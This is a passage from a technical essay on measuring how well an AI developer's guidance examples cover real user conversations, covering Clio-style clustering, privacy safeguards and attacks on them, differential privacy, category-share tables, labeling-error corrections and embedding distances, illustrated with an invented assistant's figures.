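| A user pastes in a history question marked "(1 Point)" | Answer a multiple-choice history question | Whether to do work that someone may be grading |
| A teacher pastes in her own history quiz and asks for an answer key | Answer multiple-choice history questions | Nothing notable |
| A job applicant pastes in a timed programming test | Write a short program | Whether to do work that someone may be grading |

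Clustering by task groups the quiz taker with the teacher and the applicant with other programmers, while clustering by judgment groups the quiz taker with the applicant and puts the teacher in a different cluster.

Suppose the invented assistant has a guidance example about helping a teacher write a quiz, and 300 of the sampled conversations are in the history quiz cluster. Matching by task counts all 300 and adds 3 points to coverage. If 200 of those users are in the middle of a graded test, matching by judgment counts only the other 100 and adds 1 point. The 2-point difference is a real gap in coverage that the task clusters don't show.

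The same task can also leave the assistant with more or less to decide. Anthropic's June 2026 report compared conversations that produced a blog post or article. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. An assistant that gets one prompt has to decide things like tone and sources without the user. A guidance example about when to ask for clarification would be relevant to both, but the right answer may well differ.

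Questions about judgment are much less reliable than questions about topics. Anthropic says Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to topics and should not be cited for clusters based on Claude's opinion of a model's behavior or a user's feelings. Claude will also answer a question when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a study of attitudes to running, in which Claude concludes that a user who asked for book recommendations must prefer sitting still. Similarly, if the facet question were "What difficult decision does the assistant face?", Claude would report one even for a conversation about a knitting pattern. The table therefore includes a "nothing notable" answer, which Anthropic recommends for questions of this kind.

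Cluster titles can also exaggerate. Claude is prompted to describe harmful behavior specifically and to slightly prefer clusters that show it clearly, which helps find abuse. But Anthropic has found that ordinary legal guidance can be titled "uncredentialed legal advice". A policy team that trusted such titles might write guidance for problems that hardly exist.

The wording of the question needs testing too. In the 2026 pilot, the outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic withdrew one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions many times over several weeks. Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can look at the conversations behind a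 strange cluster.

A developer could reasonably group conversations by task, because the accuracy of task clusters is better known, and ask the judgment question as a second facet within each cluster. Before relying on that question, the developer should test it on a few hundred conversations that users have agreed to share, and compare the model's answers with those of two people working separately.

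Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio also can't establish what a user intends. The "(1 Point)", for example, might come from an old practice sheet. This matters less for guidance than for catching abuse, because the assistant can't know the user's intentions either, so a guidance example has to work with what the assistant can see.

### What the privacy layers remove

Clio protects users' privacy in four stages. It leaves private details out of the summaries, discards small clusters, leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions, and has a model delete any cluster whose description still contains them. Each stage removes information that a coverage study could use.

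Summarizing conversations removes much of the identifying information. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 mean that the text could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. About 10 percent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries. But sometimes a request is difficult because of the name in it. A fake resignation speech for a serving president and one for an imaginary king look the same once the names are removed. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their safeguards may hide some discussions of public figures and organizations.

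The minimum cluster size costs the most. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. If n is the number of sampled conversations and m is the minimum, a situation can have a published cluster of its own only if its share of traffic in the sample is at least

m ÷ n

If the minimum cluster size were 50, a topic would need at least 50 of the invented assistant's 10,000 conversations, or 0.5 percent, to keep its own cluster. Suppose 30 of those conversations, or 0.3 percent, come from users who are caring for a dying relative and ask how much to tell the children. Clio would either delete their cluster or absorb the conversations into a larger one about family life. The policy team has probably thought about common situations, so the ones it failed to foresee are likely to be rare, and this rule removes rare situations.

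A larger sample helps only if k grows with it. With a million conversations, the limit falls to 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. But if the developer still asks for 100 clusters, the average cluster contains 10,000 conversations, and the 3,000 about dying relatives may not get their own cluster.

Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small, which keeps their conversations in the published total but can put unrelated activities under one title. It also plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies.

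The last two stages remove details from cluster descriptions and then delete whole clusters. In the test on 5,000 conversations, none of the final descriptions scored below 4. The deletions are unlikely to be random. The final check is meant to remove clusters like employees asking about one company's internal software, and those might also be where the assistant most needs guidance about confidential documents.

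Outside researchers lose slightly more information because Anthropic's staff edited the results of the 2026 pilot before releasing them. In each study, they altered or removed about 2 to 3 percent of the clusters, which contained 3 to 4 percent of the conversations. They withheld descriptions of how users got around safeguards. Those conversations presumably include some of the hardest cases for any behavior specification.

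The minimum cluster size restricts what staff can read, but it need not make the coverage figure less accurate. A program inside the secure system can check each of the 10,000 conversations for a match, including those in clusters too small to publish, and release only the total number of matches. The developer then has an accurate percentage but no description of the rare conversations that failed to match.

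If the comparison starts after Clio has discarded the small clusters, the conversations in them have to be treated like the excluded products in the previous section. Suppose these clusters contain 8 percent of the invented assistant's sample, and half of the remaining conversations match an example. Coverage of the whole sample is then between 46 percent, if none of the discarded conversations match, and 54 percent, if all of them do.

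Screening can recover a rare situation, but only one that the developer has thought to look for. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each conversation was related to American politics or voting, and ran Clio on those that were. If one conversation in 1,000 is about caring for a dying relative, screening a million conversations would yield 1,000, enough for several clusters. The screening would cost at most about $450 if it cost no more per conversation than extracting a facet did in 2024.

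Anthropic also looks at small groups when it investigates abuse, running Clio without the minimum cluster size and without the final check on cluster descriptions. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this a different version of the system. Its results can be linked to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorized staff can see them. For example, Anthropic ran Clio for safety after it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, recognizing that it could not foresee every risk.

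In principle, those staff could also look for gaps in the guidance by going through the small clusters. They could write an invented conversation for each unfamiliar situation, so that the policy team never sees a real user's words. Users might not accept this, since they may tolerate such access for catching abusers but object to it for improving a document. The search would also miss some gaps. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio only identifies patterns across many conversations, that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove something is absent from the traffic.

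### The dispute over informal privacy

Losing rare situations would be easier to accept if the safeguards reliably protected users. Tamkin and colleagues offer test results but no mathematical guarantee, which they consider hard to apply to descriptions in ordinary language. Other researchers have since tested similar systems.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted traceable strings, such as made-up email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and checked whether they appeared in published descriptions of clusters. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained such strings leaked at least one. None leaked after Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically removed anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or similar.

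Clio doesn't publish quotations, so the first result has little bearing on it. The loss of clusters under the defense is more relevant. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, a drop of 41 percent. The published clusters still contained 93 percent of the planted strings, so they probably contained about the same share of the conversations. A coverage figure computed from the remaining clusters could look almost unchanged even though two fifths of the kinds of conversation were missing.

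*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a copy of Clio. The test data mixed synthetic medical conversations with 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the traffic, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the published descriptions. With Claude models running the copy, the attacker got the disease right for 39 percent of the patients, compared with 22 percent for a model that guessed from the known facts alone.

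Larger samples gave better protection. With 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms and guessed only when confident named a disease for 2 percent of the patients, and every guess was correct. Annamalai and colleagues consider even a few such cases a serious breach.

They also tested the model that checks cluster descriptions. In tests with four families of models, it flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which they had confidently extracted a disease. Tamkin and colleagues had measured 98 percent accuracy for their checker, but on examples with invented names, addresses and financial details added. The leaked descriptions contained no names. The checker often treated an age, a gender and a symptom as harmless, though together they can be enough to identify someone.

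Anthropic replied that it was working on better filtering and questioned how feasible the attack was. In August 2026, it reported that a team at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters in the pilot and failed. The team did trace one cluster to a popular open-source project, which is why Anthropic wants to raise the minimum number of users. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic and then get past automated and human review. It announces the dates of a sample only after the study.

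Annamalai and colleagues disagree, arguing that giving outside researchers access means some people, including the researchers' acquaintances, will know a study's design in advance and might have a motive to interfere with it. They think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one that seems most practical today.

The Imperial team tried to identify people from results that nobody is known to have tampered with, while Annamalai and colleagues showed what tampering could achieve in a small copy of the system. Both results matter less for a coverage study than for a public dataset, because a developer can keep the cluster descriptions within a small team and publish only percentages.

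### A formal guarantee and what it costs

Differential privacy offers protection that doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions. Roughly, it requires that the published results would have been almost as likely if any one conversation had been missing from the data. Formally, let M be the process that turns conversations into published results, x and x′ two sets of data that differ by one conversation, and E any set of possible results. Then

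Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

ε limits how much adding one conversation can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, adding a conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 10, the factor can be as high as about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system finds cluster centers with a version of k-means that adds random noise, then assigns each conversation to the nearest center. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent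 words. A model writes the cluster's title from those words, without access to the conversations or their summaries.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's output. The score was 0.723 with the weakest protection (ε = 10 for the clustering step) and 0.078 with the strongest (ε = 2), where the number of clusters had dropped from about 3,700 to 300. The first step toward stronger protection, from ε = 10 to 8, cut the score by 36 percent but the number of clusters by only 11 percent. They suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but they could not tell which.

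The titles that remain can be too vague to use. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the unprotected system put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A policy team that saw only the second title could not tell that the conversation was about languages. Still, a model asked to compare the two systems' summaries chose Urania's in 62 to 70 percent of cases. Liu and colleagues think people might notice the lost detail more than the model did.

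The protection seems to help. Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a version of Urania with ε set to 25, a setting too weak for practical use. With Claude models, 48 percent of the attacker's confident guesses were right against Urania, compared with 100 percent against the copy of Clio.

Better algorithms may reduce the loss of detail, but they can't eliminate it, because differential privacy limits how much any single conversation can influence what gets published. A situation that only one user has raised therefore can't show up reliably in the results, however important it may be for the guidance.

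Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so a person with 200 conversations in the data gets much weaker protection. The invented assistant's sample has only one conversation per user, so protecting each conversation also protects each user.

A formal privacy guarantee makes the coverage figure only slightly less accurate. If 5,000 of the invented assistant's 10,000 conversations match an example, the developer can add noise to that count with the method Urania uses for its own counts. At ε = 1, the noise typically changes the count by about one conversation, or 0.01 percentage points, while the margin of error from sampling is about 1 point. The developer could publish the coverage figure with a strict guarantee and share the more detailed cluster descriptions only with the few people who decide which examples to write.

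## Comparing examples and traffic category by category

The simplest way to compare the invented assistant's 40 guidance examples with its 10,000 sampled conversations is to sort both into the same categories and count how many fall in each.

The developer first lists the categories, with a definition and a few borderline cases for each, and fixes the list before seeing any counts. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to merge two categories because one has no examples. A language model then labels every conversation and every example with the same prompt. If the policy team labeled its own examples and the model labeled the conversations, a gap in the results could mean only that the two labelers disagree about where "study" ends and "writing" begins. An example may be a single request while a conversation may run to 40 messages, so it probably helps to have the model summarize both and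 label the summaries.

As with a facet question, the developer should compare the model's labels with those of two people working separately. The prompt needs work if the two people agree with each other but not with the model, and the category definitions need work if the people disagree with each other.

The developer then counts both columns and ranks the differences. For the invented assistant, the result is as follows.

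| Category | Conversations | Share of traffic | Examples | Share of examples | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3,200 | 32.0% | 2 | 5.0% | +27.0 |
| Writing | 2,400 | 24.0% | 4 | 10.0% | +14.0 |
| Study | 1,500 | 15.0% | 3 | 7.5% | +7.5 |
| Agent tasks | 190 | 1.9% | 0 | 0.0% | +1.9 |
| Law and money | 600 | 6.0% | 3 | 7.5% | −1.5 |
| Fiction | 500 | 5.0% | 5 | 12.5% | −7.5 |
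| Personal advice | 700 | 7.0% | 6 | 15.0% | −8.0 |
| Health | 900 | 9.0% | 8 | 20.0% | −11.0 |
| Suspected misuse | 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 22.5% | −22.4 |

Agent tasks are the only category with no examples. If one example in the same category is enough for a match, 9,810 conversations are matched and traffic coverage is 98.1 percent. But that count includes 3,200 coding conversations, and the coding category has only two examples. If the developer requires three examples per category, coding no longer counts and coverage falls to 66.1 percent. With five, it falls to 21.1 percent. The data don't determine the right threshold, so the developer should report coverage for several.

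The order of the gaps also depends on the measure. Coding ranks first by difference in share, with agent tasks fourth, far behind. Agent tasks rank first by conversations per example because they have no examples, followed by coding (1,600) and writing (600). Both rankings are only suggestions about what to read next, and deciding which gaps to fill requires other information.

### One number for the whole table

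The total variation distance condenses the table's last column into a single figure. If pᵢ is a category's share of traffic and qᵢ is its share of the examples, the distance is

½ · Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if no category contains both conversations and examples. The positive differences in the table add up to 50.4 points and the negative ones to −50.4, so the distance is 0.504.

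Coding, writing, study and agent tasks make up 72.9 percent of the traffic but 22.5 percent of the examples. The difference is again 50.4 points, and no other selection of categories gives a larger one. To match the traffic's proportions, the developer would have to replace about 20 of the 40 examples with examples from these four categories. Even 40 conversations drawn at random from this traffic would have an average distance of about 0.15 from it, because the sample is so small.

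A distance of 0.504 does not by itself make the set bad. A set with the same proportions as the traffic would contain about 13 coding examples and none about misuse, where a wrong answer could do the most harm. If the developer replaced eight of the nine misuse examples with coding examples, the distance would fall to 0.304 and coverage would stay at 98.1 percent, but the guidance might well be worse. Replacing just one misuse example with one about agent tasks would lower the distance only slightly, to 0.485, but would raise coverage to 100 percent.

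The distance combines two kinds of mismatch. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) measures them separately. It groups the behavior of real users and of 24 language models simulating users into shared categories, then compares the shares. A simulator has low precision if it does things that real users rarely do, and low recall if it fails to do things that they do. Both are faults in a simulator because it is supposed to resemble users. The nine misuse examples would count as low precision and the missing agent examples as low recall, but a policy team needs to worry only about the missing examples.

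The total variation distance is more useful for comparing two samples of traffic. If the developer labels a new sample every month, the distance between this month's shares and last month's shows how quickly a coverage figure is going out of date.

### How the size of a category changes coverage

Suppose the developer splits coding into four categories: explaining code (500 conversations), writing new code (1,200), fixing errors (900) and setting up software (600). Both coding examples are about explaining code. The other 2,700 coding conversations no longer share a category with any example, so one-example coverage falls from 98.1 to 71.1 percent, even though the examples and the traffic haven't changed.

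The split doesn't change the total variation distance. Explaining code has 5 percent of both the traffic and the examples, so it adds nothing, and the other three parts together contribute the same 27 points that coding did as one category. Splitting a category can raise this distance but never lower it.

As long as each example belongs to one category, splitting a category can never raise coverage. With a single category called "requests", coverage is 100 percent, and with a separate category for every conversation, it is close to zero. A developer who splits only coding will make its coverage look worse than that of health or writing just by having examined it more closely. One reasonable rule is to split a category wherever the right answer would depend on different parts of the specification, and to apply that rule to every category before computing coverage.

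The same effect appears in real data. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents into two lists of categories based on the US government's database of occupations. One list contains domains of work, such as law or management, and the other contains skills, such as getting information. The tasks cover 56.5 percent of the domain list and 85.4 percent of the skill list, because a single task usually belongs to a narrow occupation but uses several general skills. Either percentage alone could give a reader quite the wrong idea of how broad the benchmarks are.

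Adding more examples does not necessarily cover more domains. WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, has 12,251 tasks but covers only 8.7 percent of the domains, while GDPval covers 47.8 percent with 220 tasks drawn from many occupations.

Wang and colleagues also compared the number of benchmark tasks in each domain with the number of people who work in it. Computing and mathematics account for 7.6 percent of US employment but dominate the benchmarks. Management gets 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples and law 0.3 percent, although most of the work in both is digital. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark makers favor work that is easy to specify and check. Writers of guidance examples could similarly drift toward requests whose right answer they find easy to explain.

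Even a well-chosen category can contain very different requests. The invented assistant has eight health examples for 900 conversations, one of the better ratios in the table. But all eight might be about drug doses while most users ask about diets, test results and sick children. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that assigning a work task to a domain shows that the task is relevant to the domain, not that it is representative of it. Before relying on a row of the table, a developer can check for this problem with little effort by listing the clusters inside the category and seeing which contain an example.

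### Categories taken from the specification

The headings and rules in a specification already give policy teams a list of categories. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals is the most thorough example, with 596 prompts for 225 clauses.

One prompt tests whether a model follows instructions from the business that deploys it. The business has set up a bot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic ones to choose from, so a compliant reply contains just one. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher checked that each was realistic and tested its clause. Each prompt has a short rubric that explains what counts as compliance. To check the rubrics, the team wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the verdicts each rubric produced.

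These methods are good for giving every clause a fair test, but the suite doesn't record how often each clause comes up in real traffic. OpenAI's models scored between 72 percent (GPT-4o) and 89 percent (GPT-5 Thinking), and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking these unweighted scores too seriously. Suppose a model complies 95 percent of the time on one clause and 60 percent on another. The unweighted average is 77.5 percent. If 99 percent of real conversations involve the first clause and 1 percent the second, the weighted average is almost 95 percent.

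A developer could add the missing column by having a model pick the clause that matters most in each sampled conversation. Some clauses would be too general to be useful categories. For example, one clause requires the assistant to follow all applicable instructions, which is relevant to almost every conversation, so the model could assign most of the traffic to it. The developer would have to leave such clauses out or ask the model for the most specific clause that applies.

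The larger drawback is that categories taken from the specification miss situations its writers didn't think of, because those situations have no heading. Model Spec Evals also leaves out images and agent work for now, and uses mostly simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and plan to add more prompts.

### Categories taken from traffic

Alternatively, the developer can take the categories from clusters of real conversations and then look for an example in each. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) follows the same order with benchmarks. It uses survey data and usage logs to identify six things people commonly do with language models: summarizing, getting technical help, having work reviewed, structuring data, generating text and looking up information. It then checks which benchmarks test each of these, and finds well-suited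 benchmarks for four of the six.

A category list built from traffic can include unfamiliar uses. Clusters depend on the facet question and change between runs, so a developer who wants to compare tables from month to month should write the category definitions from one set of clusters and keep those definitions fixed.

It may be best to combine the two lists. Categories from the specification show which of its rules come up often in use, and categories from traffic show which common activities the specification's headings leave out.

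### Several attributes at once

Many hard cases are hard because they combine features that are routine separately. A question about medication is routine, and so is a request to act without asking for confirmation, but it is hard to decide whether an agent should reorder someone's medication without asking. A list of topics cannot show whether any example combines the two.

Suppose the developer labels each item with its topic (the nine categories in the table), what the user wants (information, advice, a finished text or an action) and who else the answer affects (nobody, a particular person or the public). There are 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 combinations. If each example illustrates one combination, 40 examples leave at least 68 combinations without an example. A fourth attribute with five values would bring the total to 540. The number of combinations grows in the same way in *Assessing and Remedying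 Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018), which looks for thinly covered combinations in datasets such as criminal records.

Software testers have long dealt with this by checking only small combinations, such as pairs. The three attributes give 36 pairs of topic and want, 27 of topic and affected person, and 12 of want and affected person, or 75 in all. Each example contains three pairs, and 36 carefully chosen examples could contain all 75.

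*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) adapts the idea to compare one dataset with another, for example training data with the data a system meets in operation. If T is the set of pairs that occur in traffic and S is the set that occur in the examples, the uncovered share is

|T \ S| ÷ |T|

where T \ S contains the pairs found in traffic but not in the examples, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. The result is 0 if the examples contain every pair seen in traffic and 1 if they contain none. If 70 pairs occur in the invented assistant's traffic and its examples contain 42 of those, the figure is 28 ÷ 70, or 0.4.

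Pairs that never occur in the traffic don't count against the examples, which is an advantage over listing every possible pair. But a pair that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 2,000 times. The developer can fix this by adding up the traffic in the uncovered pairs, although a few mislabeled conversations can then make a gap appear or disappear when the pair is rare.

### Categories taken from inside a model

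*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) took its categories from concepts found inside a language model instead of from people. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the components respond to a recognizable subject, such as English football, and another model writes a label for each.

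To measure how well a benchmark covers a concept, the researchers fed the benchmark's questions to the model and recorded how strongly each question activated the concept, averaged over the question's length. They then divided the concept's total by the average total for all concepts. A score of 1 means the benchmark covers the concept as much as it covers the average concept.

The main test used ten benchmarks and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A small number of concepts got most of the coverage, including one for discussions of English Premier League football. The entire suite missed 314 concepts, about 1 percent, including one for the assistant explaining why it needs more information and one for regulatory compliance. A concept for keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay was among the ten with the lowest coverage. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30 percent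 of the concepts, but these gaps matter less because a math benchmark, for example, doesn't need to cover most of them.

The missing concepts are close to the subjects of guidance examples. They may be missing partly because the researchers analyzed the benchmarks' questions, while concepts such as politely declining presumably show up most strongly in an assistant's replies. A developer applying this method to guidance examples should therefore include the recommended replies.

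The scores barely changed when Bohacek and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the questions and repeated the analysis 100 times. Concepts from a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, led to similar themes but not the same list.

The main study compares benchmarks with what a model represents rather than with what its users ask, so a concept missing from the benchmarks may rarely come up in use. To measure traffic coverage, a developer would run the sampled conversations through the same model and look for concepts that activate often on the conversations but rarely on the examples. A program could do this without anyone reading the conversations. The method would still miss any situation for which the model has no concept, a limitation Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge.

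### A comparison with real user questions

The most complete published comparison of this kind concerns benchmarks about climate change. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) collected 6,070 questions that people had asked language models: 1,706 from WildChat, 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,033 from ClimateQ&A, a service that answers the French public's questions about climate. They compared these with 3,083 benchmark questions from ClimaQA, which language models had generated from textbooks. Experts had checked 540 of the ClimaQA questions.

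The researchers labeled each question by topic, intent (what the asker wanted) and the form of answer it called for. A model first proposed topic labels freely, producing 10,730 across eleven collections of climate texts. Models then merged near-duplicates, and the researchers condensed the results by hand into 25 topics. The lists of intents and forms were fixed from the start.

GPT-5 mini could give each question up to three labels of each kind, in order of importance. With three labels, the first counted for 3/6 of the question, the second for 2/6 and the third for 1/6. This is a sensible way to handle a conversation about several things. In the invented assistant's table, such a conversation has to go in a single row.

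Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of real questions. Users asked much more about climate policy and the move to clean energy, which the benchmark barely covered. About 60 percent of the benchmark was fact lookup, roughly 40 points more than in real use, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. The shares of different answer formats differed by up to 37 points. Benchmark questions called for a single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer, while users mostly needed paragraphs and lists.

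Much of the benchmark was about atmospheric science, so the differences in intent and form might have come from the topic alone. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions on that topic, and the differences remained. Matching by topic would have hidden them. A developer can run the same check on any large category in the invented assistant's table, such as by comparing users' health requests with the requests in the health examples.

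The three sources of real questions had very similar topics even though they came from different websites, so the gap is less likely to be a peculiarity of one group of users. The human check, in which six people labeled 150 texts with two people per text, is less reassuring. The model's topic labels overlapped with a person's by 0.71 on average, where 1 means identical labels and 0 means none in common. Agreement between the two people, corrected for chance, was about 0.6 for topics and 0.74 for forms. Errors of this size could plausibly produce a gap of 5 points, but not one of 63. The benchmark's form labels came from its own answer types rather than from GPT-5 mini, so the comparison of forms did not use the same labeler on both sides.

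Guidance examples exist to explain difficult decisions, so they don't need to follow the distribution of real questions. Liu and colleagues recommend following that distribution when designing benchmarks, which makes sense for a benchmark whose score is supposed to show how well a model serves its users.

### Looking for clusters where two measures disagree

A table of shares shows where examples are scarce but not where users need them. A developer could look for both at once by adapting a method from Anthropic's Clio paper. Tamkin and colleagues used it to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For each cluster of conversations, they then plotted the average rating against the share that the classifiers had flagged.

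The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line). The useful clusters were those far from the trend. The classifiers had flagged many conversations that Claude rated as harmless, about résumés, profile pictures and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Claude rated as concerning.

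To find gaps in guidance, the developer could replace the flag rate with a match rate, which is the share of a cluster's conversations that match an example. The developer could also replace the concern rating with a difficulty rating, which measures how much judgment the assistant needs. Suppose one of the invented assistant's clusters is about converting recipes, with a match rate of 0 percent and an average difficulty of 1.2. Another is about contesting a parent's will, with a match rate of 10 percent and an average difficulty of 4.1. Both have few matches, but the second is more worth reading because its conversations require more judgment. A cluster with many matches and low difficulty might show where the team has written unnecessary examples.

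This works only if the difficulty rating is roughly right. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's concern rating as the truth after finding that it ranked 200 conversations much as human reviewers did (a rank correlation of 0.84). A difficulty rating would need its own test, because people may agree less about what is difficult than about what is harmful. If both measures were wrong about a cluster in the same way, the cluster would still sit on the trend and the error would go unnoticed. Averaging can also hide a few very hard conversations in an easy cluster.

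### When the labeler makes mistakes

Labeling errors do the most damage in small categories. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Let θ be the true share of a category, r the share of its members that the labeler recognizes, and f the share of everything else that it puts there by mistake. The measured share is then

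m = r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

Nearly all items fall outside a rare category, so even a tiny f adds many false members. If the true share is 0.1 percent and f is also 0.1 percent, about half of the items assigned to the category don't belong there.

The invented assistant's misuse row has a measured share of exactly 0.1 percent. Solving the equation for the true share gives

θ = (m − f) ÷ (r − f)

If the labeler recognizes 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of other conversations, the corrected estimate drops from 10 conversations to between five and six. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent, the estimate drops to zero. Chance adds to the uncertainty, because a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

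A hand-labeled sample of 200 conversations is far too small to distinguish an f of 0.05 percent from one of 0.1 percent. Authorized staff could more quickly read the ten flagged conversations and count the mistakes. This would not reveal misuse the labeler missed, but Dobi and colleagues show that false alarms distort the measured share of rare categories much more than misses do.

Corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that searched 2,977 British police logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable, and found them too often. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found reduced the share of logs in the "uncertain" category from 17.3 to 5.7 percent. The estimates for rarer vulnerabilities remained imprecise, partly because people had reviewed so few logs.

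In a table with many rows, a conversation wrongly left out of one category is counted in another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) extends the correction to this case with a confusion matrix, a grid that records how often the labeler gives each label to items of each true category. People label a sample to fill in the grid, and the analyst uses it to estimate the true shares from the measured ones. With nine categories, the grid has 81 cells. A random sample of 200 of the invented assistant's conversations would contain about four agent tasks and probably no misuse, so most of the cells for those categories would be empty or nearly empty. The paper suggests merging rarely used categories before applying the correction. Here that would remove the only row without an example, so it seems better to label extra conversations from the small categories and weight them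 to correct for the oversampling.

Labeling errors affect coverage most when they move conversations between categories with examples and categories without them. Confusing health with personal advice doesn't change coverage, because both have examples. But if a tenth of the conversations labeled as coding are really agent tasks, in which the assistant edits files and runs programs by itself, then 320 more conversations have no example, and coverage is 94.9 percent instead of 98.1. The developer should therefore check labels most carefully where a category without examples is easily confused with one that has them.

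### Conversations that fit no category

The invented assistant's nine rows add up to exactly 10,000, so the labeler put every conversation in a category, which should make the developer suspicious. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the model could not assign a domain to 8.0 percent of the benchmark tasks or a skill to 3.7 percent, even though the lists of domains and skills came from a database of the whole US labor market. Liu and colleagues had an "Others" category for texts that fitted none of their 25 topics or had nothing to do with climate. It contained 4,085 of 46,346 texts, or about 9 percent, and they left these out of the analysis.

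Leaving out conversations that fit no category is reasonable in a study of known topics, but a developer looking for unforeseen situations should start with them. The labeler needs an "other" option, and the developer should keep those conversations in the total and count them as unmatched. If 300 of the invented assistant's conversations moved from categories with examples to "other", coverage would fall from 98.1 to 95.1 percent. A guidance example labeled "other" must not count as a match for these conversations, because they may have nothing in common except that they didn't fit elsewhere. The developer can cluster them separately and consider any sizable cluster as a candidate for a new category.

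An "other" option only helps with conversations that fit none of the category definitions. The 30 users are caring for a dying relative and want to know how much to tell the children, so their conversations fit the definition of personal advice. That category has six examples, so all 30 conversations count as matched, even if the examples are about quarrels with roommates and whether to change jobs.

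## Measuring how close the examples lie to real conversations

Distances between embeddings don't depend on category headings. The developer can embed the conversations and the examples with the same model, then measure the distance from each conversation to its nearest example. The 30 conversations about dying relatives should be far from all 40 examples.

As with category labels, it helps to have one model summarize both the conversations and the examples with the same prompt, and then to embed the summaries. For the invented assistant, 10,000 conversations and 40 examples give 400,000 distances, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds, but turning those distances into a coverage figure is harder.

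### The distance to the nearest example

Write x for the embedding of a conversation and eⱼ for the embedding of example number j. The distance from the conversation to its nearest example is

d(x) = minⱼ ‖x − eⱼ‖

Many tools report cosine similarity instead, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ. If all embeddings have length 1, as is common, the two measures are linked by

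‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 · cos(x, y)

so a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63, and both put the examples in the same order.

The simplest coverage figure is the share of n conversations that have an example within a fixed radius r:

fixed-radius coverage = (1 ÷ n) · Σᵢ 1[d(xᵢ) ≤ r]

Suppose five conversations lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and two guidance examples lie at 1.5 and 4. The distances to the nearest example are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 6. With a radius of 1, coverage is 3/5. It rises to 4/5 at a radius of 1.5 and doesn't reach 5/5 until the radius is 6.

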